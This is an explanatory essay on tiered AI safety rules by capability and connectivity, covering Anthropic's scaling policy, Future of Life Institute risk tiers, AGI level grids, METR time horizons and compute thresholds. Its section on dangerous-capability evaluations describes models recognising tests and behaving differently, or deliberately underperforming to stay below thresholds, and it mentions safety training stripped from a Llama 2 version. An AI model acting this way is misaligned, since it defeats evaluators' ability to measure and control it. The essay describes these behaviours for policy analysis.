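# Setting AI Safety and Ethics Requirements by Capability Level and Network Connection

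## What it means to tier requirements for AI

Tiering, in AI policy, means sorting AI systems into classes and requiring more of the people who build or use systems in some classes than in others. For example, one system might compose music on a laptop with no internet connection, while another is an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent writes code, answers email, browses the web and pays for things from an account its owner has funded. The music generator is unlikely to do anything worse than produce a tune too close to a copyrighted song. The agent could drain the account, send fraudulent messages to strangers, or break into a company's computers while carrying out an innocent task.

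Hardly anyone would put the same duties on a networked AI agent and a music generator running on an offline laptop. It is harder to say which duties each should carry, partly because the agent can both do more kinds of things and reach more of the world. If the agent ran on the offline laptop, or the music generator could publish straight to a streaming service, it would be less obvious which system should carry stricter duties.

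### Trigger, tier and requirement

A tiered scheme has three parts. The trigger is the measurable fact that puts a system in a tier, such as a test result or the amount of computing used to train it. The tier is a class of systems that all face the same requirements. The requirements are what a developer or user of those systems must or must not do.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the AI company's voluntary rules for managing the most serious risks from its models, gives a clear example. If a model succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help, it was placed in the tier ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who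 has them can run the model.

Rule-makers cannot measure harm that has not happened yet, so they base triggers on something they can measure and hope that it tracks the harm. If it tracks badly, harmless systems face heavy rules and dangerous ones escape them. Many disputes that seem to be about tiering in general are about whether a particular trigger tracks harm well.

Requirements range from light to very heavy. A developer may have to register a project or test a model for dangerous abilities. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's evidence, while in an ethics review, a committee can ask whether the project should go ahead at all. Security rules require developers to protect the model from theft and, in some schemes, to prevent it from harming the outside world. An approval rule requires developers to get permission from an authority before they start work or release a product,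 while a prohibition bars anyone from building the system.

The timing of a requirement also matters. A test required just before release doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only in-house. Anthropic therefore kept two lists in 2023, one for the risks of letting people use a model and one for the risks of possessing it, since an unreleased model could be stolen or could itself escape. Holding back is still most visible at release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

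### Preventing catastrophe and treating people properly

The duties in these schemes serve two purposes, and conflating them causes much confusion. Some duties exist to prevent catastrophe. In 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. Other duties are ordinary ethical ones that apply to almost any technology with power over people. A bank that uses software to refuse a loan should be able to explain the refusal. An employer should not screen job applicants with a program that marks down women, and a firm that hires people to label training data should pay and treat them decently.

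Ordinary duties apply even to simple systems. A narrow, old-fashioned, offline program that ranks job applications can still unfairly keep somebody from getting a job. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, Hanssen and Nichele (2019) worried that debate about general AI would draw attention away from problems with systems already in use, such as bias and the lack of anyone to hold accountable. They also wanted restrictions to attach to the application, arguing that society regulates lawyers, not the word processors they use. They wrote as if general AI were too remote to plan for, which now looks mistaken, but their point about ordinary harm does not depend on that assumption.

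When a scheme places no requirements on its bottom tier, readers need to check which kind of requirement is missing. Anthropic's lowest level in 2023, which included a chess-only program as an example, carried no safety measures. But the policy addressed catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handled bias, misinformation and privacy separately. The separation was not complete, because the next level up included usage rules and published model descriptions. Anthropic explained that models with no significant potential for catastrophe still pose legal and ethical risks.

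### Capability and connection

A narrow AI system is one built for a fixed, limited set of tasks, however well it does them. General AI handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2014), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, a general system would pursue its goals across very different environments as consistently as Deep Blue, a narrow system built for chess, pursued victory across different board positions.

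An AI is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best humans at it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. A system that outperforms the best humans across most tasks is a superintelligence. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". The terms "narrow", "general" and "superhuman" therefore mix how many things a system can do with how well it does them. They don't form a single scale, so the exact tests for capability levels have to measure the two separately.

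The other scale is network connection. At one end, an isolated system has no data connection to outside networks. Engineers call this an air gap when the separation is physical. At the other end, a networked system can send data to, or act on, computers outside its own environment. Many systems fall in between.

Connection matters because the damage a fault does depends on what the system's output affects. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, gave the example of an optimizing program that exploits a flaw in its simulator, which is amusing in an experiment but dangerous in a self-driving car or a factory's control system. They also cautioned that an AI is useful only if its output reaches the world, even if only through a person who reads the answer and acts on it. This applies to every isolated system, including the offline music generator, whose owner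 can carry a song out on a memory stick.

### The laboratory model

Designers of AI tiers have borrowed most from biology. Laboratories that handle infectious organisms work at one of four biosafety levels, each adding working practices, protective equipment and building controls to the level below. The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. At level 4, according to SafetySkills' *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*, staff enter through an airlock and work either at a sealed cabinet or in a full-body suit with its own air supply. The laboratory normally occupies its own building or a completely isolated area, and filters clean the air before it leaves.

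Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups by how severe the disease is and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. But the trade publication Lab Manager stresses that a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, not a fixed property of the organism. The same microbe can call for different levels depending on what scientists plan to do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. Applied to AI, this would mean that a model's tier depends on its use and setting as well as its abilities.

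A system of committees grew up alongside the physical controls. In the mid-1970s, scientists working with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) called a voluntary halt to some of their experiments. At a conference at Asilomar in California, they then drew up containment rules and excluded certain experiments altogether, such as cloning dangerous pathogens. Local biosafety committees now review this research, and the amount of review depends on the experiment. Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it requires approval from both the committee and the director of the NIH, while buying genetically modified mice is generally exempt.

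### Early proposals for AI

The proposal to treat AI research in a similar way predates the systems to which people now apply it. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2013) set out an argument he had first presented in a 2011 conference paper. Society already restricts some research because it may harm the subjects, as with certain medical experiments, and some technologies because they may harm everyone, as with nuclear and biological weapons. Yampolskiy placed part of AI research in the same category. He considered work on narrow systems, such as programs that sort mail or check spelling, "certainly ethical" and no threat to human existence, but wrote that "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) research should be considered unethical."

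Yampolskiy argued that a truly general system could solve any kind of problem and improve itself repeatedly, so it might outcompete people in every domain, make them unnecessary and expose them to extinction. It might also be conscious in something like the human way, in which case experiments could make it suffer. He proposed review boards like those for medical research, with AI experts deciding whether each project concerned a limited domain or might lead to general AI. Projects that might lead to general AI would lose access to funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for work on safety and control.

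The claim is milder in a longer version, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, where Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) objected to general AI research "without careful safety design in advance". Their restrictions begin with supervision but still end in a ban. They cited Asilomar as evidence that such restraint can hold, since biologists had largely followed its guidelines for decades despite the competitive advantage of breaking them.

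This scheme has two tiers, and it has two weaknesses that later schemes have had to deal with. First, it relies on a forecast. A board would have to judge what a line of research may lead to, and the research behind today's general language models looked for years like work on translation and text prediction. A board in 2013 might well have approved it with little scrutiny. Second, the scheme calls narrow research "ethical" because it cannot end humanity. The makers of a spelling checker owe no duties against catastrophe, but narrow research can still be unethical, as when it produces a biased hiring program.

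The boards would not consider network connection when sorting projects. Yampolskiy and Fox discussed sealing an advanced AI off from the world, but as a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence, not as grounds for lighter review. Other writers doubted that review would work in any form. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this early debate took place, records the objection that regulation would have to be global to succeed, while nations might be racing one another. Partly for that reason, McGinnis argued in 2010 that government should leave the development of general AI unregulated and fund research into making it safe.

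*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) applies the biological model to AI in much more detail, with four risk groups that match the biological ones. Jordan had noticed that ethics boards make very different demands on researchers when nobody has specified what counts as risky, and hoped that fixed categories would prevent this in AI. Group 1 includes programs that adjust a video game to its player, group 2 includes diagnostic software that might erode doctors' own skill, and group 4 includes self-replicating superintelligence. Projects in the higher groups would go to a federal committee as well as a local one.

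Unlike Yampolskiy, Jordan also sorted projects by network connection. Releasing a self-replicating or self-correcting system into a loosely controlled, networked environment would call for federal advice, while teaching demonstrations on "contained or non-networked systems" would need no review.

A level 4 laboratory must be sealed because the virus is dangerous, whereas Jordan's exemption lets researchers meet fewer requirements if their system has no network connection. These two uses of isolation can conflict, because a system dangerous enough to need isolation should still be reviewed. The conflict may never arise in a classroom exercise, but Jordan named no risk group in the exemption and so set no limit on how capable the demonstrated system could be.

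Anthropic's 2023 levels follow the older, stricter use. The company modeled them "loosely" on the biosafety levels, made the measures cumulative in the same way, and treated containment as an obligation once a model became capable enough. It also acknowledged where the comparison fails. Biologists can study the most dangerous pathogens, which already exist, and design a laboratory to suit them, but the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic likened the work to building an airplane while flying it.

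Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds and uses the name ASL-3 for a set of protections, but it no longer bases its recommendations for the industry on safety levels. Anthropic instead asks developers who cross a threshold for a strong argument that their systems are safe, because it still cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will then be enough.

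## Narrow, general and superhuman: defining the capability levels

"Narrow", "general" and "superhuman" cannot be levels on a single scale, because the first two describe breadth and the third describes skill. Stockfish, a program that beats every human at chess and does nothing else, is both narrow and superhuman, so it would belong at both the lowest level and the highest.

A scheme that attaches duties to capability levels has to separate the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs. It also needs tests exact enough that two people applying them to the same system get the same answer. The best-known attempts separate breadth from performance well but are less successful at providing exact tests.

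### Skill against breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid. The rows measure how well a system performs tasks compared with people. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, with generality covering only non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
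|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

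The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill, so a program's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple code, but weaker mathematics and factual accuracy kept them at Level 1.

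Morris and colleagues expected "most" tasks to mean a very high share, but less than 100% because people's abilities are uneven too, and they declined to commit to a figure such as 90%. They also didn't list the tasks, and proposed that testers keep adding new ones. Leaving these points open is reasonable in a research vocabulary but would be a serious gap in a law, because a company that wanted to stay out of a tier could dispute which tasks belong on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), similarly argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification and that no agreed procedure exists for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

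The two columns, narrow and general, are also a coarse measure of breadth. A phone assistant and a program that only plays chess both count as narrow, though the assistant does many more things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead grade generality in steps.

The grid also does not measure danger. Stockfish shares a cell with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, although mistakes and misuse matter far more in biology than in chess. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, therefore add a separate scale for the field in which a system works. Systems used in biological design, aviation or critical infrastructure go into a higher tier than their general ability alone would put them in.

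Morris and colleagues connected their levels only loosely to risk. They expected the most extreme dangers at the virtuoso and superhuman levels of general AI, and thought that below the expert level most harm would come from what people do with the systems. They also warned that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, since one that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous well before its overall level looked alarming.

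### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, adds a third property in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Its requirements become stricter with each of the three properties that a system has to a high degree.

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention.
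- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and can learn new tasks to a significant degree.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, uses almost the same tests in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), but he counts a system as autonomous if it performs such tasks "or can easily be made to perform" them. A language model by itself only produces text, but a programmer can connect it to a web browser and a command line in an afternoon, and then it can act. Under the institute's wording, a developer could release the bare model in a lower tier and leave customers to turn it into a higher-tier system. Aguirre's wording prevents this but leaves room for dispute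 over what "easily" means.

Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their grid and gave it a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. They reasoned that capability makes a degree of autonomy possible, but designers and users decide how much control to hand over, so a highly capable system can still work as a mere tool. In 2023 they expected fully autonomous assistants to become workable only at about the virtuoso level of general AI. Companies have begun selling agents without anyone certifying that their systems have reached that level. The definition also required an agent to behave as people intend without constant supervision, which a product launch doesn't establish.

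The term "agent" would make a poor trigger for requirements on its own. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, and noted that people use the word for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal through many steps and one that adapts over time. Toh and Jain's scale is easier to check. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming, and at level 2, it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority over outside actions, and at level 4, it can acquire resources, create sub-agents or change its own deployment. An inspector could establish most of this from the system's settings and logs.

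### Five hard cases

The table applies both schemes to five systems. The institute classified AlphaFold, GPT-3 and o3, and Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold and a fully self-driving car. The other entries follow from the definitions and are open to argument.

| System | Place on the grid | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Superhuman, narrow | Weak | Weak | Strong |
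| Driverless car | Virtuoso or superhuman, narrow | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert |
| GPT-3 (2020 language model) | Emerging at most, general | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| o3 (OpenAI reasoning model) | Emerging or competent, general | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Frontier agent, December 2026 | Competent or higher, general | Strong | Strong | Strong |

AlphaFold is easy to classify. Both schemes rate it as better than every human at one task, with no breadth. The Future of Life Institute puts it in the same tier as GPT-3, which could talk about almost anything but was often wrong. They share a tier only because each is strong in just one of the properties the institute counts.

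Counting strong properties is more misleading for the driverless car. A car that drives as well as an expert has two, the same number as o3, which could answer doctoral-level science questions. But the car can kill a pedestrian and cannot help anyone synthesize a poison, while roughly the reverse is true of o3. A regulator who knew only that each system scored two would not know what to test, so any report of the score needs to name the properties it counts.

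The schemes also disagree about game-playing programs. The institute lists MuZero, which learned chess, Go and a set of video games without being told the rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Morris and colleagues classify its close relative AlphaZero as narrow. Whether a program that can learn many games counts as broad depends on whether one judges its ability to learn or the range of games it plays, and neither definition specifies which to use.

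o3 shows what Aguirre's extra phrase does. As a model that answers questions it has two strong properties. Connected to tools, it could carry out many-step tasks, and under Aguirre's test that possibility might be enough for a third.

The frontier agent, for instance GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools, has all three, so the institute's scheme would call it AGI. The grid gives a less definite answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same coding and optimization tasks. The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time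 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It seems safe to call such a system "competent", but whether it is "expert" is debatable, and no score can settle the question because nobody has built the benchmark that the grid requires.

### Training compute

Any trigger based on these levels needs a way to measure capability. Toh and Jain list three candidates, in order of increasing cost and fidelity: training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations.

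A developer can easily estimate training compute before training begins by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Neither of the other measures is available at that stage, because both require testing a model that already exists. Lawmakers have used compute as a stand-in for capability partly because a rule that requires permission before training can be based on little else.

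Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a process called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Aguirre would therefore count the compute used for both models in the small model's total. That total also includes data preparation and later fine-tuning, but not trial models that people looked at and discarded.

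Even an exact count of the compute a model uses is a poor guide to what it can do. A large model of protein shapes and a large language model may use the same amount of compute but have very different abilities. The relation between compute and ability also changes over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and a regulator sets the threshold exactly there. Suppose also that better methods divide the compute it needs by three each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After t years the ability takes 10²⁷ / 3ᵗ FLOP, which is 3.3 × 10²⁶ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three. By then a developer can build the dangerous model with less than 4% of the compute that triggers the rule. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year instead, 10²⁴ FLOP would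 be enough after three years, a thousandth of the threshold.

The regulator could lower the threshold by the same factor every year, and Aguirre would let an international agency do so to compensate for better algorithms. But the agency would have to estimate how fast algorithms were improving while that rate was changing. Each cut would also extend the rules to developers who use older, less efficient methods and whose models are nowhere near dangerous. Toh and Jain conclude that a large training run can put a model in a higher tier, but a small one should not excuse it from testing.

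### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Unlike compute, it measures performance directly, but it can be used only once there is a model to test. Two familiar problems are contamination, when the answers have leaked into the training data, and saturation, when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores are too close to distinguish them.

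METR's time horizon is meant to avoid saturation by using a scale with no upper limit. Testers record how long skilled people take to finish each task. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

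A law could place any model with a horizon above 24 hours in the next tier, but the measurement can be too imprecise to show whether a model qualifies. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that the organization put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could have been well below the 24-hour line or far above it. At the current pace of doubling, that interval covers about thirteen months of progress. It was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test suite, which contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a human would take.

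Time horizon estimates also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, and some recent horizons fell by up to 20%. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single estimate, but a tier boundary depends on a single estimate. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. That might be tolerable for a rule with a long notice period, but not for one that decides whether a model can go on sale next week.

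Equal ratios on the scale don't mean equal gains either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The measured horizon also depends on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, found that horizons were about a fifth as long when a model had to succeed 80% of the time, and that performance was much lower on messier, less structured work. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer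 Ramez Naam calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. Those ratios compare horizons extrapolated from a different index with figures that the two companies compiled on their own tasks, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. A large gap between test suites and office work is still plausible, given what METR found about messy tasks.

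A legal tier also could not depend on this test in practice, because nobody is obliged to run it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some releases entirely.

### Best performance and consistent performance

Every number so far rests on the assumption that a model has one level of skill at a task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. From these runs they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

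The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer standard. The gap between the two scores widens quickly further down the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Most of this shortfall comes from multiplying the success rates of four questions. On average, Gemini 4 Carbon got a question right on all four tries 93.8% of the time. If its failures on the four related questions were independent, it would complete 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the families. It completed 80.5%, so failing one question is only a weak predictor of failing the next. Usually the model has the ability but makes an occasional mistake. But about half of the shortfall across models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the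 18 models failed the same version and mostly solved the other three.

The experiment doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, which makes the models look worse. Individual people scored 90.8%, below the best models, and they answered only once, not sixteen times. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each of sixteen questions, with independent mistakes, would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time.

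People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 short questions, also finds consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do without effort. But the weakness is uneven, and different models fail on different questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), at least 85% of participants correctly answered each of 518 questions. All eleven strong models solved 261 of those, and only two were missed by nine or more models.

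This unevenness makes it hard to place a system on the grid. A system can be superhuman at mathematics and below the median adult at counting mugs, so its level depends on how many tasks of each sort the tester includes. The problem matters less if a scheme specifies which harm it is meant to prevent. A criminal who uses a model to look for a way into a hospital's network can try a hundred times and needs only one success, so a tier meant to prevent catastrophe should be based on the model's best performance. A hospital that uses the model to read drug labels needs it to be right every time, so the tier for that use should be based on how well the model performs consistently. A model that often fails may still be dangerous in the first case, and too unreliable for the second.

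Consistency also depends on how long the user lets a model reason. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 63.1% of the families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% to 67.6%. Each model's weights and training compute were the same at both settings. Testers therefore have to use the highest setting available to users, or they will assign the model too low a capability level.

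### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Of the three measures, tests for dangerous capabilities are the most directly relevant to safety rules. They check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or copy itself to new machines, rather than how clever it is. Toh and Jain would use them to set the boundary of their highest tier. They are also the most expensive measure, since they need specialists and a secure place to work. Like benchmarks, they are run after training, when the model already exists and could be stolen.

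A model that completes an attack in a safety test has the ability, but one that fails may have been given poor instructions or too little time. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as an expert system that was only competent in most people's hands, because few knew how to prompt it. That gap was harmless in an image generator, but in a safety test it would put a dangerous model in a low tier. Publishing the tests would help outsiders check the work, but it might also give malicious developers a target to train for.

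The result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Toh and Jain point out that once anyone can download the weights, others can retrain the model, merge it with another or put it inside an agent, and no one is required to repeat the test. Researchers removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. If the original passed because it refused to help, its result is no evidence that the altered copy would pass.

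A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in the years before 2015, when their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions check and ran the engine more cleanly than on the road. An AI model can do this without being programmed to, because test scenarios have telltale features that a capable model can notice, such as implausibly convenient evidence or a company with no history. Developers now look for signs that a model has recognized a test and report them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in use, and one that deliberately does badly could stay below a capability threshold. Both problems are likely to get worse with capability, so tests may be least reliable for the most capable models, which most need testing.

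Even careful measurement may leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already crossed it.

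Both positions rest on much the same evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR spent months inside Anthropic and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies in the middle of that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information, which may well be a sound reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

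## Proposals that raise the requirements with capability

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed the most complete published scheme for tying duties to capability. Regulators would assign a system to a risk tier from RT0 to RT3 by counting how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) it has to a high degree. A system would enter RT4 because of the computing it uses, whatever its abilities. A month later, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) presented a version with the same tiers and training rules but different conditions for deployment.

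| Tier | Trigger | Before training, both versions | Before deployment, institute | Before deployment, Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No property strong | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One strong | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, with red-teaming | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT2 | Two strong | Registration with a national authority | Approved assessment putting the risk of major harm below an authorized level | Approved safety case doing the same, plus independent audits with red-teaming |
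| RT3 | All three strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal verification that the system meets its specifications | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk is below an authorized level and that the system meets its specifications |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap | Same ban | Same ban |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as always stopping when someone presses a switch.

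The institute borrowed the numerical standard at RT2 from other industries. In its example, an American nuclear plant may operate only if government-appointed experts accept the company's calculation that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year.

The training rules are hard to apply because developers must forecast a system's tier. They have to register an RT2 system, or get a plan approved for an RT3 system, before there is a model to test. Aguirre partly addresses this problem with a separate rule that developers report the computing used for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

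Deployment needs approval in every country where people can use the system. A company can block access to a hosted service from countries that have not approved it, but it cannot do this once it publishes a model's weights. An RT2 model would therefore need approval from every country that has adopted the scheme before anyone could release it for download. Aguirre wants no exemption for open-weight models, and tells assessors to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

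### From formal proof to safety case

Aguirre's requirements are lighter than the institute's at RT1. The institute would have authorities audit every system with one strong property. Inspectors would therefore have to red-team a music generator on an offline laptop once it wrote songs as well as a professional, because it would then count as strong in intelligence. Aguirre asks for a safety case at this tier only where the risk and the use justify one, so a regulator could leave the music generator alone. Aguirre is stricter at RT2, because developers need independent audits as well as the numerical bound.

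The largest change is at RT3. The institute wanted mathematical proof that the system meets specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre keeps that list, adds alignment with human values, and accepts a safety case instead of a proof. The two changes belong together because a property must be defined exactly before anyone can prove that a system has it, and nobody knows how to do that for alignment with human values. A safety case can instead draw on test results, inspection of the model's internals and limits on what the system can reach. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a safety case requires an assessor to judge whether it supports its conclusion.

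Aguirre's wider definition of autonomy, which includes systems that "can easily be made to" act alone, also affects when the duties begin. Suppose a company registers a question-answering model as an RT2 system and trains it. A customer later adds tools that put it in RT3, which requires an approved plan before training. But the model has already been trained, and the customer had no part in that. Under Aguirre's wording, the company would have needed approval before training the model.

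Under this wording, hardly any system can stay general, intelligent and passive. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and suggests training models with weak planning ability, or models that avoid questions about taking action. The leading developers are instead training their models to use tools on long tasks, so most of their models would go straight to RT3.

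The definition makes sense only if "easily" means both that the tools take little effort to connect and that the system has a reasonable chance of finishing the task. Hobbyists were running GPT-4 in self-prompting loops within weeks of its release in 2023, but those early agents usually got stuck, and both versions list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy.

### Four systems and their duties

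AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT1. Its developer could train it without telling anyone. Before release, it would need an audit under the institute's version and perhaps a safety case under Aguirre's. Aguirre notes that counting strengths can put systems for dangerous subjects in too low a tier. He says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but the tier table has no rule that would put it there.

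A driverless car that drives as well as an expert is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so it belongs in RT2. Its maker must register the training and show that the risk of major harm is below the authorized level. The maker can show this because cars crash often enough for engineers to count crashes per million miles.

o3 is also in RT2 under the institute's version, and perhaps in RT3 under Aguirre's. Its developer would find the number much harder to produce, because a chatbot rarely does major harm and the harm depends on who is using it and for what.

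A current agent, such as Claude Fable 5.2 with a browser and a command line, is clearly general, and its autonomy is hard to deny. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. A developer might dispute the agent's intelligence. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. But the institute counted o3 as strong on the evidence of human-level reasoning and doctoral-level science answers, and Fable 5.2 passes that test easily, so it belongs in RT3. If a regulator accepted the employee standard instead, the agent would drop to RT2, and under the institute's version its developer would have to provide a risk estimate instead of a proof.

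### Whether anyone can meet the RT3 standard

Nobody can meet the institute's version for a frontier agent today. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that such proofs were possible for "quite short programs and simple properties". A frontier model consists of billions or trillions of learned numbers, and the institute wants a proof that the model will never resist being turned off. Better proof-writing software can help find the proof, but someone would still have to define "resist" for every message the model might send and every person who might read it.

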